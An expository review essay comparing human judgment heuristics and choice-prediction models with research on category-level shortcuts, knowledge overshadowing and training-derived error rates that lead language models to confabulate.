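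It also has to identify the substitute in advance, which is difficult because, according to Kahneman, there is no finite list of possible substitutes. In one survey, students reported how happy they were with life and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. The researchers could predict this because they had chosen the substitute and brought it to the students' minds. Without such control, researchers can easily find an attribute that matches an answer after they have seen it.

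### The dispute over vague labels

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had criticised the programme for years on these grounds, among others. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) responded in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, and Gigerenzer (1996) answered in the same journal issue with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*.

Gigerenzer argued that the heuristics explain too little because nobody had specified when people use them or how they work. He also argued that they explain too much, because researchers can find one to fit almost any result afterwards. Researchers can cite representativeness when people give base rates too little weight and anchoring on the base rate when people give them too much, so the heuristics don't predict which error people will make.

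He also disputed that some of the answers were errors. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and in some studies 20 to 50 percent of participants seemed to read "Linda is a bank teller" as implying that she was not a feminist. When researchers asked about frequencies instead of the probability of a single case, the share of participants making the Linda error fell from about 85 percent to 20 percent or less. Forecasting errors therefore requires first settling what the right answer is, and then expecting the error rate to depend heavily on the wording.

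Kahneman and Tversky replied that representativeness needs no definition in advance because researchers can measure it by asking people how well each outcome fits a description. They considered rankings like those in the Tom W. study the most direct evidence for the heuristic, and said nobody had successfully challenged it. They accepted that people usually underweight the base rates stated in a question rather than ignore them. Base rates have more influence, for example, when they come after the description or vary from one question to the next.

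In a postscript, they compared their heuristics to the Gestalt principles of perception, such as the tendency to see similar items as a group. Those principles are useful even though they do not determine how people group the items in every picture.

The reply is convincing where researchers already know that people rely on similarity, because they can then use separate ratings to predict the errors without a theory of what makes things similar. But they cannot use the ratings to predict which heuristic people will use on an unfamiliar kind of question. That was Gigerenzer's main objection, and the Gestalt comparison is largely a concession to it.

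### A rule precise enough to be wrong

Gigerenzer wanted models that make surprising predictions an experiment could refute. One of his examples, from work with Daniel Goldstein, was the prediction that people can judge more accurately when they know less. The rule behind it, later called the recognition heuristic, is that if you recognise only one of two things, you assume it ranks higher on whatever you are judging.

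Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger, and the pairs come at random from a list of 100 cities. They recognise 50 of the cities. When they recognise only one city in a pair, it is the larger one 80 percent of the time. When they recognise both, their other knowledge gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, and when they recognise neither, they guess. They will recognise exactly one city in about 50.5 percent of the pairs, both in 24.7 percent and neither in 24.7 percent, so

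accuracy = 0.505 × 0.80 + 0.247 × 0.60 + 0.247 × 0.50 ≈ 0.68

Someone who recognises all 100 cities can never use the heuristic. If their other knowledge is no better, they will be right only 60 percent of the time.

The rule specifies when it applies and what answer it gives, so an observer who knows which cities a person recognises can predict individual answers, including the wrong ones. If people often choose the city they do not recognise, the predictions are wrong and the rule needs changing.

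### From a list of biases to a forecast

Even precise rules may not produce a forecast, because several can apply to the same choice and imply different answers. In one classic experiment, 72 percent of participants preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a certain 5, as if they gave the rare prize too much weight. In another, people chose repeatedly and saw the results. They preferred a 10 percent chance of 32 to a certain 3 in only 32 percent of their later choices, even though the gamble was worth slightly more on average. A list of biases that includes both overweighting and underweighting of rare events does not show which to expect when people read the odds and also see some results.

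The economist Alvin Roth suggested that researchers who explain such anomalies should print a toll-free number in their papers and be ready to answer questions about when their models apply. Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017) responded to this criticism in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*. They defined a large family of choices between two options that varied along 11 dimensions, including the payoffs, the probabilities and whether people knew the odds. Participants made each choice 25 times and were paid according to one randomly selected trial. They saw no results for the first five trials, but after each later trial they saw what both options had paid.

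Thirty of the problems tested for 14 known anomalies, all of which appeared, though usually more weakly than in the original studies. The organisers drew another 60 at random from the same family. They published the results for all 90, along with a model of their own, and invited other researchers to build a better one. Contestants had to submit a program before they saw the 60 new problems in the final test, and the program that best predicted how often participants chose each option would win.

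The organisers called their model BEAST, for "Best Estimate And Sampling Tools". It predicts that a person will choose option A over option B if

(*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ) + (*S*ₐ − *S*ᵦ) + noise > 0

where *V* is the average payoff the person expects from each option. *S* is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines, using some mixture of four methods:

- drawing outcomes according to the actual odds or, once results are available, from past trials
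- treating every possible outcome as equally likely
- assuming the worst outcome, under certain conditions
- considering mainly whether an outcome is a gain or a loss

The last three methods are biased, and people use them less as they see more results. After *t* trials with results, the probability of using one of them is

β / (β + 1 + *t*^θ)

where β sets the strength of the initial bias and θ sets how quickly experience reduces it. With β = 3 and θ = 0.5, the probability is 75 percent before any results, 60 percent after one and 36 percent after 19.

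The same person can give rare events too much or too little weight, depending on how they judge the odds. Treating both outcomes of a gamble as equally likely gives a rare prize far too much weight. But if the prize comes up one time in ten and the person recalls only three past trials, there is a 73 percent chance that none of them included the prize. As people gain experience and rely on recall more often, the predicted bias can therefore change from overweighting the prize to underweighting it.

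Twenty-five teams submitted models, and the 12 highest-ranked were all variants of BEAST. Three entries, none of which made the top 12, were based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 model in which people distort both the value of outcomes and their probabilities. Seven entries relied on machine learning or similar statistical methods, and four of these came last.

The winning model had a mean squared error of 0.0089, which means its predictions of how often people chose an option were typically off by about 9 percentage points. BEAST was typically off by about 10 points, compared with 8.5 on the problems used to build it. Its forecasts predicted the next participant's choice about as well as the average choices of 12 people who had already faced the same problem.

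After the competition, Erev and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, on the original 90 problems. It would have come last with only the basic description of each problem, but it matched BEAST once they gave it 13 measures based on that model's psychological ideas. Removing the measures of average payoff made its predictions much worse. A list of biases would not include attention to average payoffs, because it is not a bias. People chose the option with the higher average payoff about 70 percent of the time in the new problems with known odds, so forecasting their errors also required a model of what they usually got right.

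The winner was not significantly better than 12 other models, so the competition is better evidence for the ideas that the successful models share than for any one model. The new problems also came from the same family as the old ones, and all the participants were students at two Israeli universities. BEAST was less accurate about individuals. It predicted that people would repeat their previous choice less than 65 percent of the time, but they did so more than 80 percent of the time. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues made individual behaviour a separate task in the *2018 Choice Prediction Competition* and asked what psychology could add to machine learning.

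### What a heuristic needs in order to predict errors

Taken together, the experiments and the dispute suggest four conditions that a heuristic must meet to predict errors:

1. **A proxy that researchers can measure separately.** In the Tom W. study, the similarity ratings came from people who made no predictions. If the errors themselves are the only evidence that people relied on similarity, the explanation is circular. For a language model suspected of a category-level shortcut, researchers would need to find out separately what answer is typical of the category.
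2. **A stated trigger.** Predicting whether an error will occur requires knowing when people will use the heuristic and when they will correct it. The recognition heuristic has an exact trigger, since it applies only when a person recognises one of the two options. Representativeness has a looser one: people need a description to compare with a stereotype, and a reminder about statistics may stop them from relying on it.
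3. **A stated direction.** Where the proxy and the right answer disagree, the heuristic must imply which way people will err. If several heuristics apply, the forecast also needs weights for them, as in BEAST. Predicting the exact wrong answer takes still more detail, such as which city a person recognises.
4. **A test on new cases.** Researchers must fix the rule and its weights before they see the results. The new cases should also resemble those where people will use the forecast, because accuracy on more gambles from the same family is weak evidence about a medical or legal decision.

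## Which category-level shortcuts lead models to confabulate?

Researchers have found several category-level shortcuts in language models, and some come close to meeting these conditions. For example, a model that guesses a person's native language from the sound of their name relies on a proxy that researchers can measure separately, and when the name is misleading, the model tends to err in a known direction. Predicting when a model will use a shortcut is harder, especially if several could apply to the same question.

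In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that works on the training data because of an incidental pattern and fails where that pattern breaks. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a 2019 study by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen as the closest to their own. It found that language models often used grammatical shortcuts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One such shortcut would be to accept any conclusion that appears word for word inside the first sentence. This works for many pairs, but a model using it would also infer from "The judge near the lawyer laughed" that the lawyer laughed. A category-level shortcut relies instead on what is incidentally typical of the kind of thing the question is about.

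### Guessing from the sound of a name

LAMA, an early test of what language models know, had them fill in blanks such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___". Google's BERT correctly filled in "French" for Marais, an actor. But *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) found that it gave different answers for four other French-speaking actors: Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis.

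To find out how much BERT's score depended on such guesses, they tested what it associated with each name on its own. They had BERT complete the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then did the same for "Marais". If the correct answer to the original question was among the top three completions for either name, they removed the question, because BERT could have answered it from the name alone. This removed 58 percent of the questions about native language. They also removed every question whose answer was part of the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch.

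The smaller of two BERT models scored 29.2 percent on the full test, 22.3 percent without questions like the Apple Watch one, and 20.2 percent without either kind. To check whether the remaining questions were just harder, Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received, instead of the name's spelling, a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia to represent the person or thing. Its score fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent, which suggests that the original BERT lost points because it could no longer use the names.

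This shortcut helps predict both when the model will be wrong and what it will answer. If a French actor has an Italian-sounding name, the model will probably be wrong and will probably answer "Italian". The scores support this prediction only indirectly, because they measure how many answers BERT got right because of helpful names, not how many of its wrong answers matched a misleading name.

Later models guess in similar ways. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) gave invented names to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. The models could not have memorised facts about these people, yet they often answered confidently, meaning that the same answer was among the top three for at least five wordings of the question. For each model, the researchers collected more than 8,000 confident answers that could each be explained by a single shortcut.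 Some answers fitted the name, such as South Korean citizenship for Kye Ji-Su. Others repeated part of the name or fitted the wording of the question, such as London after "was born in".

Saynova and colleagues also re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on such shortcuts. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of knowledge when guessing from the name would have given the same answer, and accuracy on typical cases may be a poor predictor of accuracy on exceptions.

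### Popular facts that crowd out rarer ones

When one model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is", it named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer", so the model gave the answer that most often goes with the rest of the sentence.

They define the effect using two groups of statements in the training text, a common one with *m* statements and a rarer one with *n*. The groups share some wording, but each has its own distinguishing words and its own answer. An overshadowing error occurs when a prompt contains the rarer group's distinguishing words and the model gives the common group's answer. The error rate is

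*R* = (how often rarer prompts get the common answer) / (how often common prompts get it)

Zhang and colleagues relate *R* to three quantities:

- **Popularity, *P*:** the ratio *m*/*n*.
- **Length, *L*:** the length of the prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing words. In the North Korean example, "singer" is one word out of seven, so *L* = 7.
- **Size, *S*:** the number of parameters in the model.

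The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of random tokens, which let them control all three. They varied *P* from 2 to 100, *L* from 1 to 100 and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing one quantity at a time. In each case, *R* rose in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the quantity. For popularity,

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀)

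where α sets how steeply errors increase and *P*₀ is the ratio at which they begin. The formulas for length and size have the same form with different constants.

Each tenfold increase in *P* therefore adds the same amount to *R*. If *R* were 0.2 at *P* = 10 and 0.5 at *P* = 100, it would be about 0.35 at *P* = 32. The law can hold only over a limited range, because it gives negative error rates below *P*₀ and values of *R* that grow without limit as *P* increases. *R* should level off near 1, where the model gives the common answer equally often to both kinds of prompt.

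Larger models made more of these errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently, which may merge rare statements into the common pattern. This is another reason not to expect a stronger model's remaining errors to be random.

The law also held in a test on new cases. The researchers used the formulas from the artificial data to predict error rates for models that they then trained further on made-up facts in ordinary English, about subjects such as places, times and logic. On average, the predictions were off by 8 percent of the actual rate, equivalent to predicting 54 percent when the true figure is 50. The law also implies that the wrong answer will be the common group's answer.

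The researchers knew *P* only because they had written the training data. They acknowledge that nobody can yet measure it precisely for real facts, which people express in countless ways. The evidence for commercial models consists of a few chosen examples, which can't establish an error rate. Qwen named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, as a famous African researcher in machine learning. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a zero percent chance of being alive, but said 50 percent when the word "dead" appeared within a longer description of the box. The second example fits the law, since the extra words increase *L*.

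Researchers can look for overshadowed words without access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues hide one word of the prompt at a time and check how much the model's likely answers change. If hiding "African" makes little difference, the model was probably ignoring it. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), reports using overshadowed conditions to predict hallucinations before the model produces them, with an F1 score of up to 82 percent. F1 combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of errors that get a warning.

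The 2025 method also reduces the influence of the words that cause the model to ignore another word. On a test where the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, the method raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 8.5 to 26.8 percent. The size of the gain suggests that the ignored word was often part of the problem, although most answers were still wrong.

These errors loosely fit the definition of confabulation, because the correct fact was in the training data and the model may have learned it. Something similar happens with names that could refer to more than one thing, such as an animal or a company. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) found that models chose the right meaning 85 percent of the time on average, and as little as 75 percent when the prompt gave few clues. The models tended to choose a preferred meaning even when they seemed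 to have learned the relevant facts about the other one.

### Grammar in place of subject matter

A model may have seen the sequence of parts of speech in "Where is Paris located?" mostly in geography questions. Shaib and colleagues suspected that models use such sequences to decide what kind of answer to give. In one of their examples, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence.

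The researchers trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 statements that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, and the wording gave no other hint of the subject. A statement about countries, for example, might say only that one thing has "a fundamental association with" another. The researchers then tested the models on each fact in its usual pattern and in one used for another kind of fact, such as the genre of a creative work. They also varied the words. The table gives accuracy for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

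| Change to the wording | Pattern of its own subject | Pattern of another subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same grammar | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

Switching to another subject's grammatical pattern cut accuracy by more than half, while replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference. A model that had only learned to link Paris with France would have done equally well with any pattern, so memory of the pair cannot explain the drop. Grammar alone was not enough either, since random words in the right grammatical order usually failed. Nonsense like the Paris example was therefore not a reliable trigger.

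The experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut from data in which every subject has its own grammar, but real training text doesn't match subjects to grammar so neatly. Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested existing models on instructions from a public training collection. They treated the original instructions that a model answered correctly as its home domain and those it answered incorrectly as a foreign one, then reworded both. When they substituted synonyms in a tweet-sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 69 percent in the home domain and 36 percent in the foreign one. OLMo-2 scored 85 and 48 percent.

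These gaps are weaker evidence than the first experiment. A model that fails on an instruction once is likely to fail again after small changes to it, whatever the reason, so sorting by past success would produce some gap even if grammar had no effect. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no gap on a second task (84 versus 81 percent). Shaib and colleagues could not confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on this collection, and they did not test reasoning models. Their results suggest that accuracy will drop when a question about one subject uses the typical grammar of another, but accuracy figures don't show which wrong answers the models gave.

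### Counting the usual number of legs

Altered pictures provide the most direct evidence that models answer from the category. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models that accept images: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly identified and counted things in ordinary pictures, such as a puma's legs or the stripes of the Adidas logo. The researchers then changed one detail, such as by adding a leg or a stripe, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They had written down the typical answer to each question beforehand.

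| Altered picture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2% |
| Logos of car and shoe brands | 6% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22% |
| Chess boards with a piece missing or replaced | 26% |
| Optical illusions, in original and altered versions | 51% |

The illusion questions had only two possible answers, so 51 percent accuracy is about chance. Average accuracy over the seven tasks was 17 percent, and 76 percent of all answers matched the typical answer the researchers had written down. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 percent.

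A simple classifier that read the output of a vision component, the part of the model that processes the image, got the number of legs right 95 percent of the time, so the errors did not come from a general inability to see the details. The background helps a model recognise the subject, and removing it raised accuracy from 17 to 38 percent and cut the share of answers giving the subject's usual number from 76 to 35 percent. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. Recognising a familiar subject therefore seems to trigger the error, which is towards that subject's usual number.

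Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the picture helped very little. Drawing more samples didn't help either, since average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point over five repeats. Vo and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-5 and Grok 4, which were released after the five main models. Larger versions of the open models Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the typical wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones.

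As the models reasoned longer, they gave fewer typical answers, and accuracy rose to about 40 percent on the subset of questions the researchers analysed. Accuracy then fell even though typical answers kept declining, so other wrong answers must have become more common. This resembles Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors scatter more as models reason longer, although here too the models may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures.

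In the grid task, every cell but one contained a number of dots or lines that followed a regular pattern. When the models miscounted the exception, 56 percent of their answers matched the number the pattern implied. The researchers had invented these grids, so the models could not have memorised the expected count and had to get it from the picture. A category-level shortcut can therefore use a regularity that the model has only just encountered.

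Like Kahneman and Tversky, Vo and colleagues deliberately chose cases where the typical answer was wrong. Five-legged dogs are rare, so the low scores do not imply that these models usually miscount legs. A more realistic worry is that a model will miss the one detail that matters in a medical scan or technical drawing that otherwise looks ordinary.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Another shortcut affects whether a model answers at all, while the earlier ones affect which answer it gives. Developers train assistants to decline when they don't know something, and two research groups have found internal signals that help control whether a model declines.

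Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost exclusively for known names, and others for unknown ones. A component for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

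To test whether these components affect behaviour, the researchers changed their strength while the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" component in the smallest model made it refuse almost every time. Strengthening the "known" component made it refuse slightly less often and led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The researchers found similar but weaker effects in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. In Gemma, the "unknown" component also made later parts of the model attend less to the name, which makes it harder for them to retrieve facts about it.

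Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model says it lacks the information to answer. When it recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses this default and lets it answer. The default stays on for an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" signal artificially, Claude said fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

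The same thing can happen without any intervention. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the signal can still suppress the refusal, and Claude then makes up a plausible answer. In effect, familiarity with the name has replaced knowledge of the fact as the basis for answering, which is a form of attribute substitution. This suggests that confabulation should be most common for half-familiar names, because the model can answer correctly about famous people and tends to decline questions about complete strangers. Researchers could test this by separately measuring how familiar a name is to the model and how much information it has about the person, then checking whether errors are most frequent where familiarity is high and information is scarce.

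The mechanism helps explain when a model confabulates, but not what it will say. Once the model no longer refuses to answer, a category-level shortcut might supply the content. Even so, few people would have guessed that chess would be the typical answer when a model is asked what sport an unknown person plays.

This evidence is limited because the artificial signals in Gemma were well outside the normal range of strength, and because Anthropic estimates that its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts. Internal signals can also help predict errors when researchers don't alter them. In a small Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a component that responds to uncertainty and undisclosed information. Its strength just before the model answered separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

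Internal activity may also help to distinguish real knowledge from lucky shortcuts. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which scrambles a model's representation of a name, then restores it at one point at a time to find where this brings back the original answer. The middle layers mattered most when the model had probably memorised a fact, while late layers at the last word of the prompt were critical for guesses and shortcuts. These results are averages over examples that the researchers chose because they clearly belonged to one type, so they do not show that the method could classify every individual answer.

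### Arithmetic by partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four open models did arithmetic mostly by combining many simple rules, each of which applies to only some sums, rather than by following a general procedure such as column addition or remembering the answers. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

Researchers replaced the activity of one part of a model at a time with its activity on a different arithmetic problem and measured how the answer changed. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. For "226 − 68 =", one of these neurons becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as one of the two input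 numbers being in a certain range. No neuron calculates the result alone, but the model answers 158 because several of them make that number more likely at once.

An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one simple rule. A rule counted as a match if the sums it covers overlapped by more than 60 percent with the sums that most strongly activated the neuron. This is a loose standard for any single neuron, but disabling groups of neurons provides a separate check on whether the rules matter.

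If a model does arithmetic this way, it should make more errors where few rules favour the right number. Its wrong answers should also obey some of the rules, such as falling in the right range but ending in the wrong digit. We could then use the rules to predict both when the model will err and what kind of wrong answer it will give. But Nikankin and colleagues identified the neurons using sums that the models got right, so the list of rules does not by itself show that errors occur where rules are missing.

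Anthropic found a similar mixture in Claude. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the model estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. But when asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. Asking a model to explain its answer is therefore an unreliable way to find out which shortcut it used.

### A worked test in the style of Tom W.

The Tom W. study compared people's predictions with similarity ratings from a separate group. Researchers could apply the same idea to a model. Suppose they suspect that, when asked about the egg color of a bird species, the model answers with the color typical of the bird's family. Each question has five options: white, blue, green, brown and pink.

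1. **Measure the typical answer separately.** In new conversations, the researchers ask the model what colour most eggs in each family are, without naming any species. They use the model's own answer because a shortcut would rely on what the model treats as typical, even if that is wrong.
2. **Choose the cases in advance.** They pick 200 species whose eggs have the family's typical colour and 200 exceptions, making sure that the two groups are about equally well known.
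3. **Ask about each species and count the answers.**

| Answer | Typical species | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150 | 80 |
| Wrong, and typical of the family | – | 78 |
| Wrong, and some other colour | 50 | 42 |

For the exceptions, 78 of the 120 wrong answers (65 percent) match the family's typical colour. Each exception has four wrong options, one of which is the typical colour, so if errors were spread evenly, 30 of the 120 (25 percent) would match. Random variation would rarely change that number by more than about 10.

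However, a model can beat the even-spread baseline without using the shortcut. If it tends to answer "white", and white is typical of many families, its wrong answers will often match the family's typical colour whichever family the species belongs to. The researchers therefore also compare each wrong answer with the typical colour of another family, chosen at random from those whose typical colour is also wrong for that species. If this gives 42 matches, a general preference for common colours explains 12 of the 48 matches above the even-spread baseline, and the other 36 are evidence for the shortcut.

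The same counts give a rough estimate of how much the model knows. The model gave the family's colour for 78 of the 200 exceptions, or 39 percent. If it guesses from the family equally often on typical species, where such guesses are correct, they account for 39 points of its 75 percent accuracy there. The remaining 36 points would reflect knowledge of the species. A test made up mainly of typical species would not separate these guesses from knowledge.

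So far the researchers have only explained answers they had already seen. To test a forecast, they would choose new families, write down the typical colours and the exceptions, and predict, before questioning the model, that it will give the family's typical colour for about 39 percent of the exceptions. If the model made just as many errors but they no longer matched the typical colours, the shortcut would have failed to predict which wrong answers the model gives.

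### Competing shortcuts and explanations after the fact

Forecasts are harder when several shortcuts apply. For example, a question's wording might suggest London while the person's name suggests Sweden. Saynova and colleagues kept only the cases where they could identify a single shortcut, which made the internal differences clearer but excluded such conflicts. As with human biases, forecasters need a way to tell which shortcut the model will follow.

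The overshadowing law provides part of such a rule. In the North Korean example, either description could have overshadowed the other, and ignoring "North Korea" might have produced a famous singer from another country. By the law's definition, *L* is 7 for "singer" and 3.5 for the two words "North Korea", so "singer" should be easier to overshadow, all else being equal. But popularity also matters, and nobody has measured it for these phrases, so someone could explain either answer as overshadowing after seeing it.

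Names pose the same problem. BERT's answer of "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi fits his surname, but its answer of "Albanian" for Orane Demazis is harder to explain. Asking the model about each part of the name beforehand, as Poerner and colleagues did, makes it possible to test whether the name explains the answer.

The rule that models take phrases too literally predicted many errors on the Indian-language test by Singh and colleagues, but it also has exceptions. In Tamil, a host who tells departing guests to wet their hands before they go is inviting them to stay for a meal. Two models took this literally, as advice about hygiene, but three thought the guests should go home and eat. In a Punjabi example, an elder expresses care by telling a younger relative that they look thin. All five models took the remark as mockery, which is not its literal meaning either. This could be a second shortcut,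 in which models treat comments about a person's body as insults, but that would need its own test on new examples.

Some categories, such as the birthdays of little-known people, have no typical answer, so a category-level shortcut cannot predict which wrong answers a model will give.

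## Can error rates be derived from how models are trained?

A model has no typical answer to fall back on when asked for a little-known person's birthday, but its error rate on such questions may still be predictable from how it was trained. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that score well. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out from these stages which errors to expect, before looking at any answers.

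### Probable text is easier to produce

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, took their approach from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store thousands of seeds each year, have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Anyone who knew how the two species feed could have predicted the difference. The main pressure on a language model is to predict the next word of Internet text (autoregression), so McCoy and colleagues made three predictions:

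- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complex.
- They will do better when the correct answer is probable text, even if the task has only one correct answer.
- They will also do better when the question is probable text, but this effect will be weaker.

The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of each possible output is proportional to

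*P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

How strongly a model favours an output depends on how well the output accounts for the input and how common the output is as text. In a task such as decoding a cipher, only one output fits the input, so how common it is should not matter. But a model's estimate of the fit is imperfect. If it rates the correct but odd sentence as fitting 20 times better than a familiar one, and the familiar sentence is 100 times more common, the model will still favour the familiar sentence by five to one.

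McCoy and colleagues tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped in unlikely words of the same length to make a less probable set, and shuffled the words in those sentences to make a third set that was barely English. With a shift of 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences but only 13 percent of the shuffled ones.

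The other two predictions also held. A shift of 13 is about 60 times more common online than a shift of 2 because people use it to hide spoilers. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded the shift of 13 much more accurately. GPT-4's accuracy at encoding sentences fell from 21 to 11 percent when the input was improbable, a smaller drop than improbable outputs caused. Difficulty with spelling does not explain the errors, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9 percent of a list of 1,000 words correctly.

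The wrong answers were often biased towards ordinary text. When the letters of a sentence containing "was not exactly planned from the beginning" were shifted by 12, an unusual distance, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also counted 29 letters as 30, a number that appears much more often in writing. This resembles knowledge overshadowing, where a common association displaces a rarer one, but here the theory came from the training task rather than from a pattern in the errors.

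OpenAI's o1 was an early test of whether training a model to reason would remove the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that a preview version still decoded 47 percent of the least probable sentences, compared with 92 percent of the most probable. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, but did worse on the rare versions when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with the same letter. On acronyms, it scored 100 percent on the common version and 99.9 percent on the rare one, but used far more reasoning tokens for the rare one.

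These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024 and don't show how accurate current ones are. Later reasoning models can avoid some errors by working in smaller steps. For example, DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling out the word, according to Kalai and colleagues. A model that writes and runs a short decoding program should also avoid the cipher problem, because the program works equally well on any sentence.

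McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models cannot get the harder ones right. Their argument therefore predicts where a model's remaining errors will be concentrated, but not how many there will be. It is also hard to refute by testing a strong model, because if the model gets every case right, its accuracy can't show whether some cases were harder.

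### Facts that appear only once

A second argument does produce a number. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers facts that follow no rule, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. A model can learn such a fact only by reading it. But new text will keep mentioning lunches the model has never read about, so a model that predicts text well must assign them some probability. When it generates text, it will therefore describe lunches it has never read about, and nearly all of these descriptions will be false because there are far more false possibilities than true ones.

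To estimate how often this happens, they used a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation will be a new fact is roughly the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If many facts have appeared only once, there are probably many others that haven't appeared yet.

The argument requires the model to be calibrated, which means its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low could predict text better by adjusting them.

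Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear repeatedly in its training text, or to make mistakes on problems it could solve by learning a rule. Yet models have often invented references, even though most published articles are mentioned in several places, and they also make mistakes in arithmetic. Those errors must have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity, so counting the facts that appear only once in the training text cannot fully predict how often a model will make errors.

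### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to other kinds of error and to models that answer questions. They compared producing true statements with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are picked evenly from all the plausible false ones. If there are *E* plausible false statements, count the model as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*. It can then fail in two ways:

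- **It accepts false statements.** If it accepts a tenth of all the false statements, each with a probability above 1/*E*, it must produce one of them at least a tenth of the time.
- **It rejects true statements.** If the rejected ones make up a tenth of the training text, a calibrated model will also spend a tenth of its output on statements it considers improbable. Few of these can be true if false statements greatly outnumber true ones.

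Each half of the test contributes half of the misclassification rate, so adding the two gives

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ

where *V* is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. If *V*/*E* and δ are close to zero, a model that misjudges 10 percent of the statements will produce errors at least 20 percent of the time.

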